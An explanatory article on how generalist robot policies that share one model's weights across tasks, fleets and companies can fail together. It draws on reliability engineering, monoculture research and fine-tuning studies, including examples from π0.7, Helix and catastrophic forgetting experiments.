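# Correlated and cascading failures in generalist robot policies

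## What is a generalist robot policy, and why use one model for many tasks?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. Engineers train a specialist policy for one task, such as folding towels. A generalist robot policy is a single trained model that uses the same numerical weights to control a robot through many tasks, such as folding towels and loading a dishwasher. The user picks the task with an instruction in ordinary language.

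Developers like this arrangement because training on one task can improve performance on another. But a defect in the part of the model that all tasks use may impair work with both towels and dishes, and may affect every robot that runs the model or one derived from it. Engineers call failures correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and they call it a cascade when one failure causes the next.

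Most generalist policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, a developer starts with a model already trained on images and text. This model becomes the backbone, the large part that processes images and text for every task. The developer then adds an action head, a smaller part that turns the backbone's output into motor commands.

### From camera image to movement, and back to the camera

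Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot at a kitchen counter to "put the cup in the sink". π0.7, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example because the paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes and timings of the model's parts.

π0.7 takes images from up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear). Each camera can supply up to six earlier frames as well, spaced a second apart, and the robot adds the current positions of its joints. The instruction goes in as text. A second model of the same design can break it into smaller steps, so that the prompt contains something like "pick up the cup" at first and "place the cup in the sink" later. The prompt can also hold labels for the speed and quality of the wanted motion, and even pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds on, which a separate image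 generator produces.

The backbone has about 4 billion parameters and began as Google's Gemma3, a model for images and text. It converts all this input into long lists of numbers that encode the scene and the instruction. The action head, which has 860 million parameters, uses those numbers to compute an action chunk, a sequence of 50 consecutive commands for the joints. It does this through flow matching, which starts with random noise and shifts it towards a plausible movement in five passes.

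On most of the company's robots, a chunk of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands, which take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new chunk that the model has computed from newer images. If the cup has rolled an inch in the meantime, the new chunk can correct for it. Moving a cup to the sink in 15 seconds therefore takes about 30 to 50 passes through the same network.

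Nothing in this loop belongs to cups. When the user asks for a folded shirt instead, the prompt and the images change and the weights stay as they were. One can see this in the training objective that Ai and colleagues give:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the chunk of actions, $o$ the recent images and joint readings, $C$ the prompt, and $\mathcal{D}$ the recordings from all tasks together. Training adjusts a single set of weights $\theta$, shared by all tasks, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given $o$ and $C$. If a team instead trained ten specialists, each would have its own weights fitted to its own recordings, so a mislabelled batch of shirt data could not affect the policy for cups.

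### How a base model is made and passed on

Pretraining is the expensive stage, and it produces a base model that others can adapt. For π0.7, the company used demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control, along with public robot datasets, videos of people at work and web data. It also used recordings that its earlier models had produced during tests, including failed attempts. Earlier models can therefore influence later ones through training data, even when the later models don't reuse their weights.

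A team then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings from a particular robot or task. Each saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, Jayaraj (2026), who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, writes that a team that has downloaded a base model still has to run it, tune it on data from its own robot, and validate the result on the machine that will do the work. He is sceptical that downloading gets a team very far. Physical Intelligence's public code needs more than 8 GB of graphics memory to run a model, 22.5 GB for a light form of fine-tuning and 70 GB to retrain all the weights. A local controller must then convert the model's output into motion within the limits of the robot and its safety system, often in a loop that repeats about a thousand times a second.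 The site also changes after the robot has passed its acceptance test, for example when someone nudges a camera or a fixture moves.

An update repeats part of this cycle and replaces the old checkpoint with a new one. A company with ten specialist policies must collect data, train and test for each one, but it has a clear advantage when updating them, because it can replace the towel policy without changing the other nine. With a generalist, a new checkpoint changes the model used for every task.

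### Does training on many tasks help?

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project that came to involve 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 kinds of robot and released pretrained checkpoints, the RT-X models, for others to fine-tune. Jayaraj summarizes the RT-X results as showing that training across different robot bodies improves transfer in some settings.

Two years later, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute still saw significant uncertainty about how much of the field's success came from training on many tasks. It ran a trial to find out, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team pretrained a generalist on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 tasks of its own. On tasks from the pretraining data, it compared three policies: the pretrained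 generalist, the generalist fine-tuned on the task, and a specialist trained from scratch. On new tasks, it compared only the fine-tuned generalist and the specialist. The policies ran in random order, and the people scoring the robots did not know which one was running. Each policy got 50 episodes per real task and, with a few exceptions, 200 per simulated task.

In aggregate, the fine-tuned generalist beat the specialists on both familiar and new tasks. On a set of new simulated tasks, it needed less than 30% of the task-specific data to match a specialist. When fine-tuned on 15% of the data for one real task, setting a breakfast table, it beat a specialist trained on all of it. The generalist's advantage was larger when the team altered the test conditions. It was statistically better on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered conditions.

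Without fine-tuning, the generalist performed much worse. It only matched the specialists overall in simulation, and it did worse than them in ordinary real-world trials. Fine-tuning also hurt performance on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down. The robot never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 episodes, and the success rate was 33.5%, well below both the specialist and the untuned generalist. After the evaluations, the team discovered an error in how it had normalised the pretraining data, which may have lowered the pretrained model's scores. A similar error in training a single specialist would have affected one task, but this one could have affected all of them because they shared the same pretrained model.

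A larger study from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026), examined which kinds of extra data improve robot policies. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real episodes. They supplemented the target robot's own demonstrations with ordinary image-and-text data, recordings from other robots, and human videos with written descriptions. Each of these helped on new tasks and under changed lighting, textures and camera settings, but none made a statistically significant difference on tasks the robot had already trained on.

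They also tested how quickly a pretrained model learns hard tasks. They collected 200 demonstrations for each of three long tasks, including pouring ingredients into a soup. The model pretrained with all the useful extra data then completed 90.2% of the work on average. Lin and colleagues report this as a 42.9% improvement over a single-task policy and a 22.8% improvement over a model pretrained only on the robot's own data. The 90.2% includes partial credit for completed steps, so the share of episodes that succeeded from start to finish can't be higher.

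The Toyota studies suggest that joint training helps mainly when demonstrations are scarce or conditions are unfamiliar. A factory with one stable task and thousands of demonstrations is likely to gain the least, but it still takes on the shared defects.

π0.7 pushes a little further, because it may make the fine-tuning step unnecessary for some tasks. Ai and colleagues compared one general model with specialists that the company had earlier tuned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. The general model performed about as well, and got more done per hour on the more varied laundry and the boxes. Some of that skill came from the specialists themselves, whose recorded runs were part of π0.7's training data. When the researchers left out all recordings of autonomous test runs, performance dropped. So the result does not show that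 one could have skipped the specialists.

The evidence for transfer between robots is more striking. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data, and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. It is harder to tell how new the tasks were to the model. *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, published by The Decoder, describes training footage in which a different robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to the showcase task of loading a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is so large that they can hardly tell which tasks were absent from it.

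### What "one model" means in Helix

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has made perhaps the boldest claim for a single model. The company says in *Helix*, the announcement of its first VLA, that one set of weights covers all behaviours, from picking up objects and opening refrigerators to passing groceries to another robot, with no fine-tuning for particular tasks and no separate action heads. Those weights are, however, divided between two networks. System 2, with 7 billion parameters, processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. System 1, with 80 million, issues movement commands 200 times a second.

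Helix 02, which followed in January 2026, adds a third system. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a 10-million-parameter model that handles balance and contact a thousand times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on recordings of human motion. The company still calls Helix 02 "a single neural system". The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a three-tier architecture, and notes that Figure did not report error rates or the number of attempts for its four-minute dishwasher demonstration.

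The system has three networks, but for the spread of defects, their number matters less than which ones each task uses. Carrying a bowl and closing a dishwasher both depend on all three, so a fault in any of them can affect both tasks. The division does change the kind of fault one would expect. A defect in System 2 might make the robot choose the wrong object in many different tasks, while a defect in System 0 might leave it unsteady in all of them, even when it has the right object. The division also helps engineers somewhat with repairs, because separate networks are easier to test and improve one at a time.

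With Helix 2.5, in September 2026, the phrase took on another meaning. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure pretrained one base model on recordings of human behaviour and derived three behaviours from it: tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. It then tested them in 30 homes new to the robot, using one fixed checkpoint per task. That sounds like three models fine-tuned from a common base rather than one set of weights for everything. The base does seem to have mattered. With the same task data and architecture, a policy that started from the pretrained base completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for one that started from random weights. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that these are company figures without independent peer review.

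### Sharing across tasks, fleets and companies

"Shared model" can therefore refer to three arrangements, and a robot may be part of one without the others.

One checkpoint can serve many tasks, as in π0.7 or the first Helix, so a defect in that checkpoint can affect several kinds of work on the same robot.

One checkpoint can also serve a whole fleet. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports that on 13 May 2026 several Figure robots, all running Helix 02, sorted packages at a conveyor for eight hours. Each robot did its computing on board, so a broken processor would have stopped one machine, whereas a flaw in the weights would have been present in all of them. This risk isn't specific to generalists, because the robots did only one job that day and a fleet of specialists with identical weights would have been equally exposed.

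Finally, one base model can serve many companies. Physical Intelligence had already published some of its models, and on 13 October 2026 it released a test version of a paid application programming interface (API), similar to those offered for language models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how a customer uploads recordings from its own robot, fine-tunes a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and runs the result over the internet. The failures the customer then sees on the robot guide the next round of data collection. One early user, Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of machined parts after four days of this process.

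Physical Intelligence's partners use robots for a wide range of work. Actor runs an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah, and CloudChef and Chef Robotics work with food. Weave's robots fold laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra's pack orders in warehouses. In *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, 中村 (2026) observes that these last two jobs, though different, share a common base. Companies still have to apply for access. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that a competitor, Generalist, opened a waiting list for its own API on the same day, and that Physical Intelligence is not yet charging its partners.

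A robot controlled by a remotely hosted model also depends on the server and the network. Most of the applications in the announcement ran on remote servers, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had network problems. A robot needs its next action chunk promptly, and Understanding Robots warns that a delay of even half a second could cause a serious safety incident. Running the model on the robot would avoid network delays but make the weights easier to copy, which is one reason developers prefer to keep them on their own servers. An outage on those servers could stop work at a laundry and a warehouse at the same time, even if both models were sound.

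Physical Intelligence also says that it can update the models behind the API rapidly. Improvements and repairs can therefore reach many businesses quickly, but a mistake could spread the same way, though its effects may differ between businesses. The laundry and packing models start from the same weights and then train on different data, so a flaw in the base model might weaken in one and persist in the other. A customer who rents a model without access to its weights would have to test the robot to find out whether the flaw remains.

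## Why do tasks that share a model fail together?

Suppose a hotel's robots use one policy to clear tables, pour water and load the dishwasher, and all three jobs go wrong the morning after an update. The new checkpoint may be worse at locating clear glass, so the robots miss the tumblers in all three tasks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one shared defect directly causes all the failures. The problem might instead be a cascade, in which one failure leads to another. For example, a robot might have broken a tumbler while clearing a table, and the shards then jammed the dishwasher.

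*Dependent Failures* (Zio, 2025), a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common cause and the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America as an example of a cascade. In a cascade of that kind, several components share a load. When one fails, the others have to carry more, which makes them more likely to fail too.

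Engineers do not fully agree on the boundary between common-cause and cascading failures. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that after almost five decades of analysis engineers still have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. The 1980 definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive excludes any failure that results from another failure.

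By that standard, much of what people call cascading across tasks is common-cause failure. The towel and cup tasks both fail because they use the same faulty weights, not because one failure causes the other. In the hotel, the test is whether the dishwasher job would have failed even if the robots had never touched the tables. If it would have, halting the robots at the tables won't help, and someone has to restore the previous checkpoint.

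Failures do cascade between tasks, and one way they can spread is through training data. When a model is trained on recordings of its predecessors, as π0.7 was, a flawed behavior from one task could reappear in others.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a batch of mislabelled recordings. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several units to that fault, and their examples include shared software, staff, procedures and environment. In a generalist policy the shared weights are an obvious coupling factor, but ten specialists from one company have coupling factors too. They probably use the same cameras and data-processing code, and learn from demonstrations by the same operators. Treating specialists as independent is therefore an idealization, though a useful starting point.

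### Twenty tasks and one release

Suppose the hotel uses robots for twenty tasks, and each task has a 2% chance of a serious defect in any given release. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

If twenty independent specialists each have a 2% chance of failing, the expected number of failed tasks is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance that three or more fail is about 0.7%, and the chance that all twenty fail is 0.02²⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁴.

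If one model replaces the twenty specialists, and any defect in it makes every task fail, then 98% of releases have no failures and 2% fail at all twenty tasks. The expected number of failed tasks is still 0.4. The chance of at least one failure drops from 33% to 2%, but the chance that all twenty fail rises to 2%.

Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm grows. If every failed task costs the hotel one day's wages for a temporary worker, the two arrangements cost the same on average. But suppose the hotel has a few staff who can cover one or two tasks, and nobody who can cover twenty. Then losing everything at once is much more than twenty times as bad as losing one task. A simple way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of the number of failed tasks, $N$, so that one failure counts as 1 and twenty count as 400. The expected harm is then

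$$\text{separate: } \mathbb{E}[N^2] = 20(0.02)(0.98) + 0.4^2 = 0.552$$

$$\text{shared: } \mathbb{E}[N^2] = 0.02 \times 20^2 = 8$$

The shared model's expected harm is about 14 times as high. For the expected harm to be equal, its defect rate would have to be about 0.14% per release instead of 2%.

Squaring the number is a choice, and it is easy to find a case that favours the shared model. If a robot prepares a room by using all twenty skills in sequence, a defect in any one of them spoils the job. The specialists would spoil it in 33% of releases, and the shared model in only 2%. Reliability engineers know this pattern well, and Zio describes it in general terms: someone who ignores dependence will be too optimistic about components that back each other up and too pessimistic about components that must all work.

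His example of backup shows how large the error can be. A system has fifteen components, each unavailable a fifth of the time, and needs only one of them to keep running. If they fail independently, the probability that the system is unavailable is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But if they all share one power supply that fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the system can't be more reliable than that power supply, so the first figure is too low by a factor of about 300,000. Similarly, a hotel's spare robot can take over when a motor breaks, but it doesn't help when the fault is in the weights, because it runs the same checkpoint.

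### When only some defects are shared

Some failures affect only one task even when the tasks share starting weights, as with Toyota's cup-turning robot, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every defect affects every task.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, handles this with one extra number. It splits the failure rate $\lambda$ of each unit into two parts:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

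The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of failures hit all units together and that the rest occur independently. Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. Zio uses $\beta = 0.1$ for screening, a deliberately cautious early calculation to find which common causes deserve closer study.

With β = 0.1, the hotel's 2% failure rate per task divides into a 0.2% chance that all the tasks fail at once and a 1.8% chance that each task fails by itself. The expected number of failed tasks hardly changes. The chance of at least one failure is 31%, close to the figure for specialists, so someone who counted only the releases with a failure might not notice that the tasks share a cause of failure. But the chance that all twenty tasks fail rises from practically zero to 0.2%.

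| Fraction of failures common to all tasks (β) | At least one task fails | All twenty fail | Expected squared number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent specialists) | 33% | about 10⁻³⁴ | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.2% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1% | 4.24 |
| 1 (every defect hits every task) | 2% | 2% | 8 |

At β = 0.1, shared defects cause a tenth of the failures but more than 60% of the expected harm under the squared measure. The shared model would cause the same expected harm as independent specialists at a defect rate of about 0.9% per task, a little less than half the original 2%. That rate is much easier to reach than 0.14%, so the case against sharing depends heavily on β.

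β is hard to estimate for a robot policy. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, estimates it with a checklist of 37 questions. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the answers produce values between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers (the units that process sensor signals and decide whether to act) and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, allows anything from 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen are fairly critical of the IEC checklist because many of its questions are ambiguous and its scores are not explained.

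Both checklists give credit for physically separating the devices and for using different designs. Twenty tasks on one set of weights would get little credit for either. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a better guess for twenty specialists from the same company than for a generalist. If so, the fair comparison is between specialists at the second row of the table and a generalist nearer the last row. In the extreme case, where the generalist's β is 1, it would need a defect rate about 6 times lower than the specialists' to break even, instead of 14 times lower.

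Another weakness of the beta-factor model is that it assumes a common cause makes every unit fail. A defect in how a policy perceives clear glass would hardly affect folding towels. The binomial failure rate model, from 1977, allows for partial damage. Shocks arrive at random, and each unit has a fixed probability of failing in a shock. Suppose 4% of the hotel's releases contain a shared defect, and such a defect breaks each task with a probability of one half. Each task still has a 2% chance of failing. The chance of losing all twenty is now about 4 in 100 million, but the chance of losing ten or more is 2.4%, and the squared harm is 4.2, still more than seven times that of independent specialists. So the risk of losing half the tasks can be high even when the risk of losing all of them is tiny.

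Nuclear engineers have moved to more detailed models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants predominantly use the alpha-factor or the multiple-Greek-letter model, which have separate parameters for events that disable two units, three units and so on. Estimating these parameters requires observing enough joint failures of each size, and Zio warns that the data for the most general version are normally unavailable even for conventional equipment.

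### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists have raised a similar concern about many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, which *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) calls algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from agriculture, where one pathogen can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. People usually take the comparison to imply that a shared algorithm does better in ordinary times but much worse after an unexpected shock.

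Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can make the overall result worse even without a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other evaluator's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

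Say the candidates are A, B and C, from best to worst, and the algorithm mistakenly ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If one of them uses a human evaluator who prefers B, they hire A and B. The firm that chooses second benefits from a fresh look at the candidates, because its errors are probably different ones. For two equally accurate rankings, the benefit of independence to that firm is

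$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\pi_1 \neq \sigma_1}\right]$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the top candidate on the other firm's list, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the true values of the first and second candidates on an independent list. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the two lists disagree about first place. So independence helps if, even when the lists disagree, the candidate at the top of a list is on average better than the one in second place.

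The theorem also requires that a firm do better when its competitor chooses less accurately. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off adopting regardless of what the other does. But if both adopt it, their hires are worse on average than if neither had.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to robots because it depends on two firms competing for the same person, and folding a towel uses up nothing that the cup task needs. It therefore gives no reason to expect a shared policy to do worse under ordinary conditions. The older argument about shocks does apply, as does the value of an independent second evaluation. If a robot keeps failing to grasp a tumbler, handing the job to another robot with the same weights is a bit like asking the same evaluator again.

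### Do adapted models inherit the defects of their base?

Most commercial robots won't run exactly the same weights, because companies fine-tune base models for their own work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report, discusses this arrangement for AI in general. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, so a robot base model is an example. By 2021, nearly all the best language systems derived from a handful of such models. The report warns that this creates "single points of failure", since every adapted model inherits the foundation model's defects. It also stresses that improving the foundation model can benefit everything built on it.

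As a general rule this seems too strong, because a defect may fade during fine-tuning, and one has to measure how much is left.

Some of the same researchers tried this a year later. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if systems share components such as training data or a foundation model, they will more often all fail the same person. For $k$ models, their measure compares how often all of them fail the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

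$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models fail})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{model } i \text{ fails})}$$

$H$ should be 1 if failures are independent. For two of the hotel's tasks, each with a 2% chance of a defect, $H$ is about 6 when β = 0.1 and 50 when they always fail together. $H$ is divided by the individual failure rates so that bad models don't get a high value unless they are also similar.

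To test the effect of shared training data, Bommasani and colleagues used records about people, including 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. They trained models for several prediction tasks, such as whether a person had a job and whether the same person had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on a different sample of the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, the models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often, although their error rates were almost identical to those of the others. The researchers call the effect reliable, but they also report cases in which it disappeared or reversed.

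This result weakens the case for using specialists as a safeguard, because the models in the experiment had separate weights and tasks and their failures still overlapped. Robot specialists trained on recordings from the same few rooms may well have similar overlaps.

The results for shared models were more surprising. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from random weights. Others were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, which the researchers either fine-tuned or kept frozen, training only a simple classifier on top. The models trained from scratch had the most similar failures, although they should have had the least similar ones if sharing a model made failures more alike.

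Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the training data explains this result. The models trained from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs and may all have learned the same quirks from them, whereas CLIP had learned from a far larger collection. If they are right, broad pretraining could make a family of robot policies less prone to shared failures than specialists trained from scratch in one laboratory. This is a conjecture based on an experiment on earrings, but it is consistent with Toyota's finding that pretraining helped most when conditions changed.

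Among the models that did use CLIP, the frozen versions failed together more often than the fine-tuned ones, as the hypothesis predicts. A separate experiment on text, which had no models trained from scratch, had a similar result for the language model RoBERTa. It also included a light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged. The resulting failures were about as similar as those from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. So the percentage of weights that two robot policies share is probably a poor predictor of how often they will fail together, and their developers would have to look at the failures to find out.

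### What retraining on the same data can't fix

A company might be able to avoid shared failures by training several models on the data it already has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically how to obtain $k$ accurate models from one dataset while making it unlikely that all of them get the same case wrong.

Whether retraining helps depends on where the error comes from. Some errors result from unlucky random choices in training, such as the initial weights, and training again with new random choices can help with these. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint error then falls exponentially with $k$, provided that the method is accurate enough on the case in question and its predictions are stable from one dataset to another.

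Other errors arise because the data lack the necessary information, and retraining does little to fix them. Suppose one in every thousand demonstrations involves clear glass. A dataset of 1,000 demonstrations then has a 37% chance of containing no clear glass, in which case no model can learn about it from that dataset, however many models the company trains. The company needs about 4,600 demonstrations to reduce that chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that sometimes no method can avoid this need for more data. To push the chance of a joint error on one particular case below $\gamma$, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$. In their proof, the critical case looks just like all the other unseen cases, so even models that guess differently are unlikely to identify it without making too many errors elsewhere.

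In an appendix they discuss a shared pretrained backbone, which is closest to the situation of robot companies that use one base model. Let $q_B$ be the chance that a model fine-tuned from backbone $B$ fails on a given case, and assume that the fine-tuning runs are otherwise independent. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_B\left[q_B^{\,k}\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}_B\left[q_B\right]\right)^k$$

The left side is the chance that all $k$ models fail when they share a backbone, and the right side is the chance when each has its own. For example, suppose that 98% of backbones lead to a 1% failure rate on clear glass, while 2% have a blind spot that raises it to 50%. A single customer's average failure rate is about 2% either way. For three customers, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.25% with a shared backbone, roughly 320 times the 0.0008% chance with separate ones. Fine-tuning the same backbone again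 would not generally remove the blind spot.

### From job applicants to tumblers

Research on monoculture mostly covers decisions about people, where the main worry is that the same person gets rejected everywhere. The closest equivalent in robotics is an object or condition that several tasks involve, such as a clear tumbler or a dim corridor. A shared defect causes joint failures only among tasks that depend on the defective capability. A robot that can't see the tumbler may fail to pick it up, fill it or put it away, but a wheel loader whose policy comes from the same base model will never encounter one.

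A classifier also gives its answer once, while a robot policy receives new images every half second or so. The policy can sometimes correct a bad start, but it can make the error worse with each movement. The overlap between wrong answers in the 2022 experiments is therefore a poor guide to the overlap between failed episodes.

Robots may be worse off in one respect, because their tasks can share more of the model. The models in those experiments shared at most a foundation model, and each task had its own classifier on top. In π0.7, all tasks also use the same action head, so an update that made the arm overshoot slightly could affect every task that requires a precise grip.

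### What if the shared model is simply better?

The hotel calculation gave both arrangements the same 2% defect rate, but a shared model might have a lower one. Its developer can devote to it all the money and testing that would otherwise be split among twenty models, and joint training can improve the policy itself. Figure's comparison of starting weights is encouraging, since policies failed in 44% of trials with pretrained weights and 91% with untrained ones. If defects fell by a similar proportion, the shared model would nearly break even at β = 0.1 but fall far short at β = 1. The comparison is loose, though, because Figure counted failed trials with particular policies, while the hotel calculation concerns defective releases.

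Pooling data also makes each task less likely to miss a rare case. In the clear-glass example, where glass appears in one demonstration out of a thousand, suppose three specialists each train on their own 1,000 demonstrations. Each has a 37% chance of never seeing glass, and there is a 5% chance that none of them does. A single model trained on all 3,000 also has a 5% chance of never seeing it. Pooling therefore cuts the risk for any particular task from 37% to 5%, without changing the risk that all three share the gap. This optimistically assumes that one example is enough and that what the model learns about glass in one task helps in the others. In Cohen and colleagues' more abstract setting, splitting the data can even be slightly better when the only aim is to avoid joint errors. Still, for gaps in the data, sharing a model looks much less dangerous than the twenty-task example suggests.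 Pooling offers no such benefit for mistakes the developer introduces, such as a bug in data processing.

Shared defects should also be easier to catch before release. Suppose a test of any one task has a 50% chance of revealing a defect that affects that task. A defect confined to one task will be missed half the time, but if the tests are independent, all twenty will miss a defect that affects all twenty tasks only about once in a million times. The tests may not be independent, though. If the developer runs them all in the same bright hall, a policy that fails in dim light may pass every one.

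When someone finds a shared defect, one repair can fix all twenty tasks, as long as retraining doesn't break anything that already worked.

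## What happens to old skills when the shared model is retrained?

Suppose the hotel's supplier tries to fix the problem with clear glass by recording a few hundred demonstrations of robots picking up tumblers and training the current checkpoint on them. The robots stop missing the tumblers but start fumbling the towels, which they had handled well before. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

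### How training on one task damages another

Training shifts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on the recorded actions. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the error on the tumbler recordings and $L_{\text{old}}$ the error on the towels. The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ points in the direction in which the tumbler error grows fastest, so each training step moves the weights $\theta$ the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$. To a first approximation, the towel error then becomes

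$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and training on tumblers also improves performance on towels. This transfer is why developers want one model. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the towel error grows. The training objective contains only $L_{\text{new}}$, so nothing penalises that growth, and it can continue for thousands of steps while the tumbler error on the supplier's screen keeps falling.

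Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, measured how much a model can lose this way. They first trained π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, to do ten tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks included hammering a block, opening a microwave and handing over a microphone, and the trained model succeeded in 90.8% of episodes. Then they trained it on two new tasks, stacking a red block on a green one and the reverse, with 50 demonstrations of each and none of the earlier data.

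The retrained model stacked blocks in 93% of episodes, but its success rate on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%. Success on six of them, including all three mentioned above, dropped to zero. Reliability engineers would call this a common-cause failure. The cause was an update that worked as its developers intended on the tasks they were training.

### Rehearsing the model's own behaviour

One remedy is to keep training on the old tasks alongside the new ones, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's base model usually doesn't have the old data. Garg and colleagues therefore made substitute data before the new training by running the old model ten times on each of the ten old tasks and recording the camera images and the model's actions. They kept the failed attempts, then trained on equal parts of these recordings and the stacking demonstrations.

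This brought the old tasks back to 70.6%, and stacking rose to 98%. The researchers also tried several alternatives:

| How the model learned to stack blocks | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only, all weights trained | 16.6% | 93% |
| New demonstrations only, small added matrices trained (LoRA) | 28.0% | 87% |
| New demonstrations only, backbone frozen | 28.8% | 38% |
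| New demonstrations and the model's own recordings | 70.6% | 98% |
| New demonstrations and stored old data | 85.6% | 97% |
| New demonstrations and stored old data, LoRA | 84.6% | 77% |

The row for the frozen backbone is the most surprising, because old skills mostly didn't survive even though the large shared part of the model stayed the same. This is presumably because the old tasks also need the action head, which the new training could still change.

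Rehearsal also preserves the old model's weaknesses. In another test, the researchers pointed the robot's head camera straight down, which cut average success on the old tasks from 90.8% to 51.6% before any retraining. Retraining on demonstrations of stacking recorded from the new camera angle lowered the average further, to 21.4%, but improved three old tasks. The largest gain was in placing a cup, which rose from 24% to 46%. When the researchers added recordings of the old model performing poorly at the new angle, the average rose to 36.0%, but the cup task fell back to 24%.

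They repeated the experiment on a real ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 usually reached for the right object but never grasped it. Fine-tuning on thirty demonstrations of picking up a red or green cube, just 2.2 minutes of data, raised success with the cubes to 65%. But when instructed to pick something up and place it in a container, the robot no longer moved its arm to the container, which it had done in 25% of trials before fine-tuning. When the training data also included the model's own recordings, the robot completed 55% of these pick-and-place trials, although nobody had demonstrated placing. The original model had completed none. The cube demonstrations apparently taught the robot to grasp, while the recordings preserved the placing motion.

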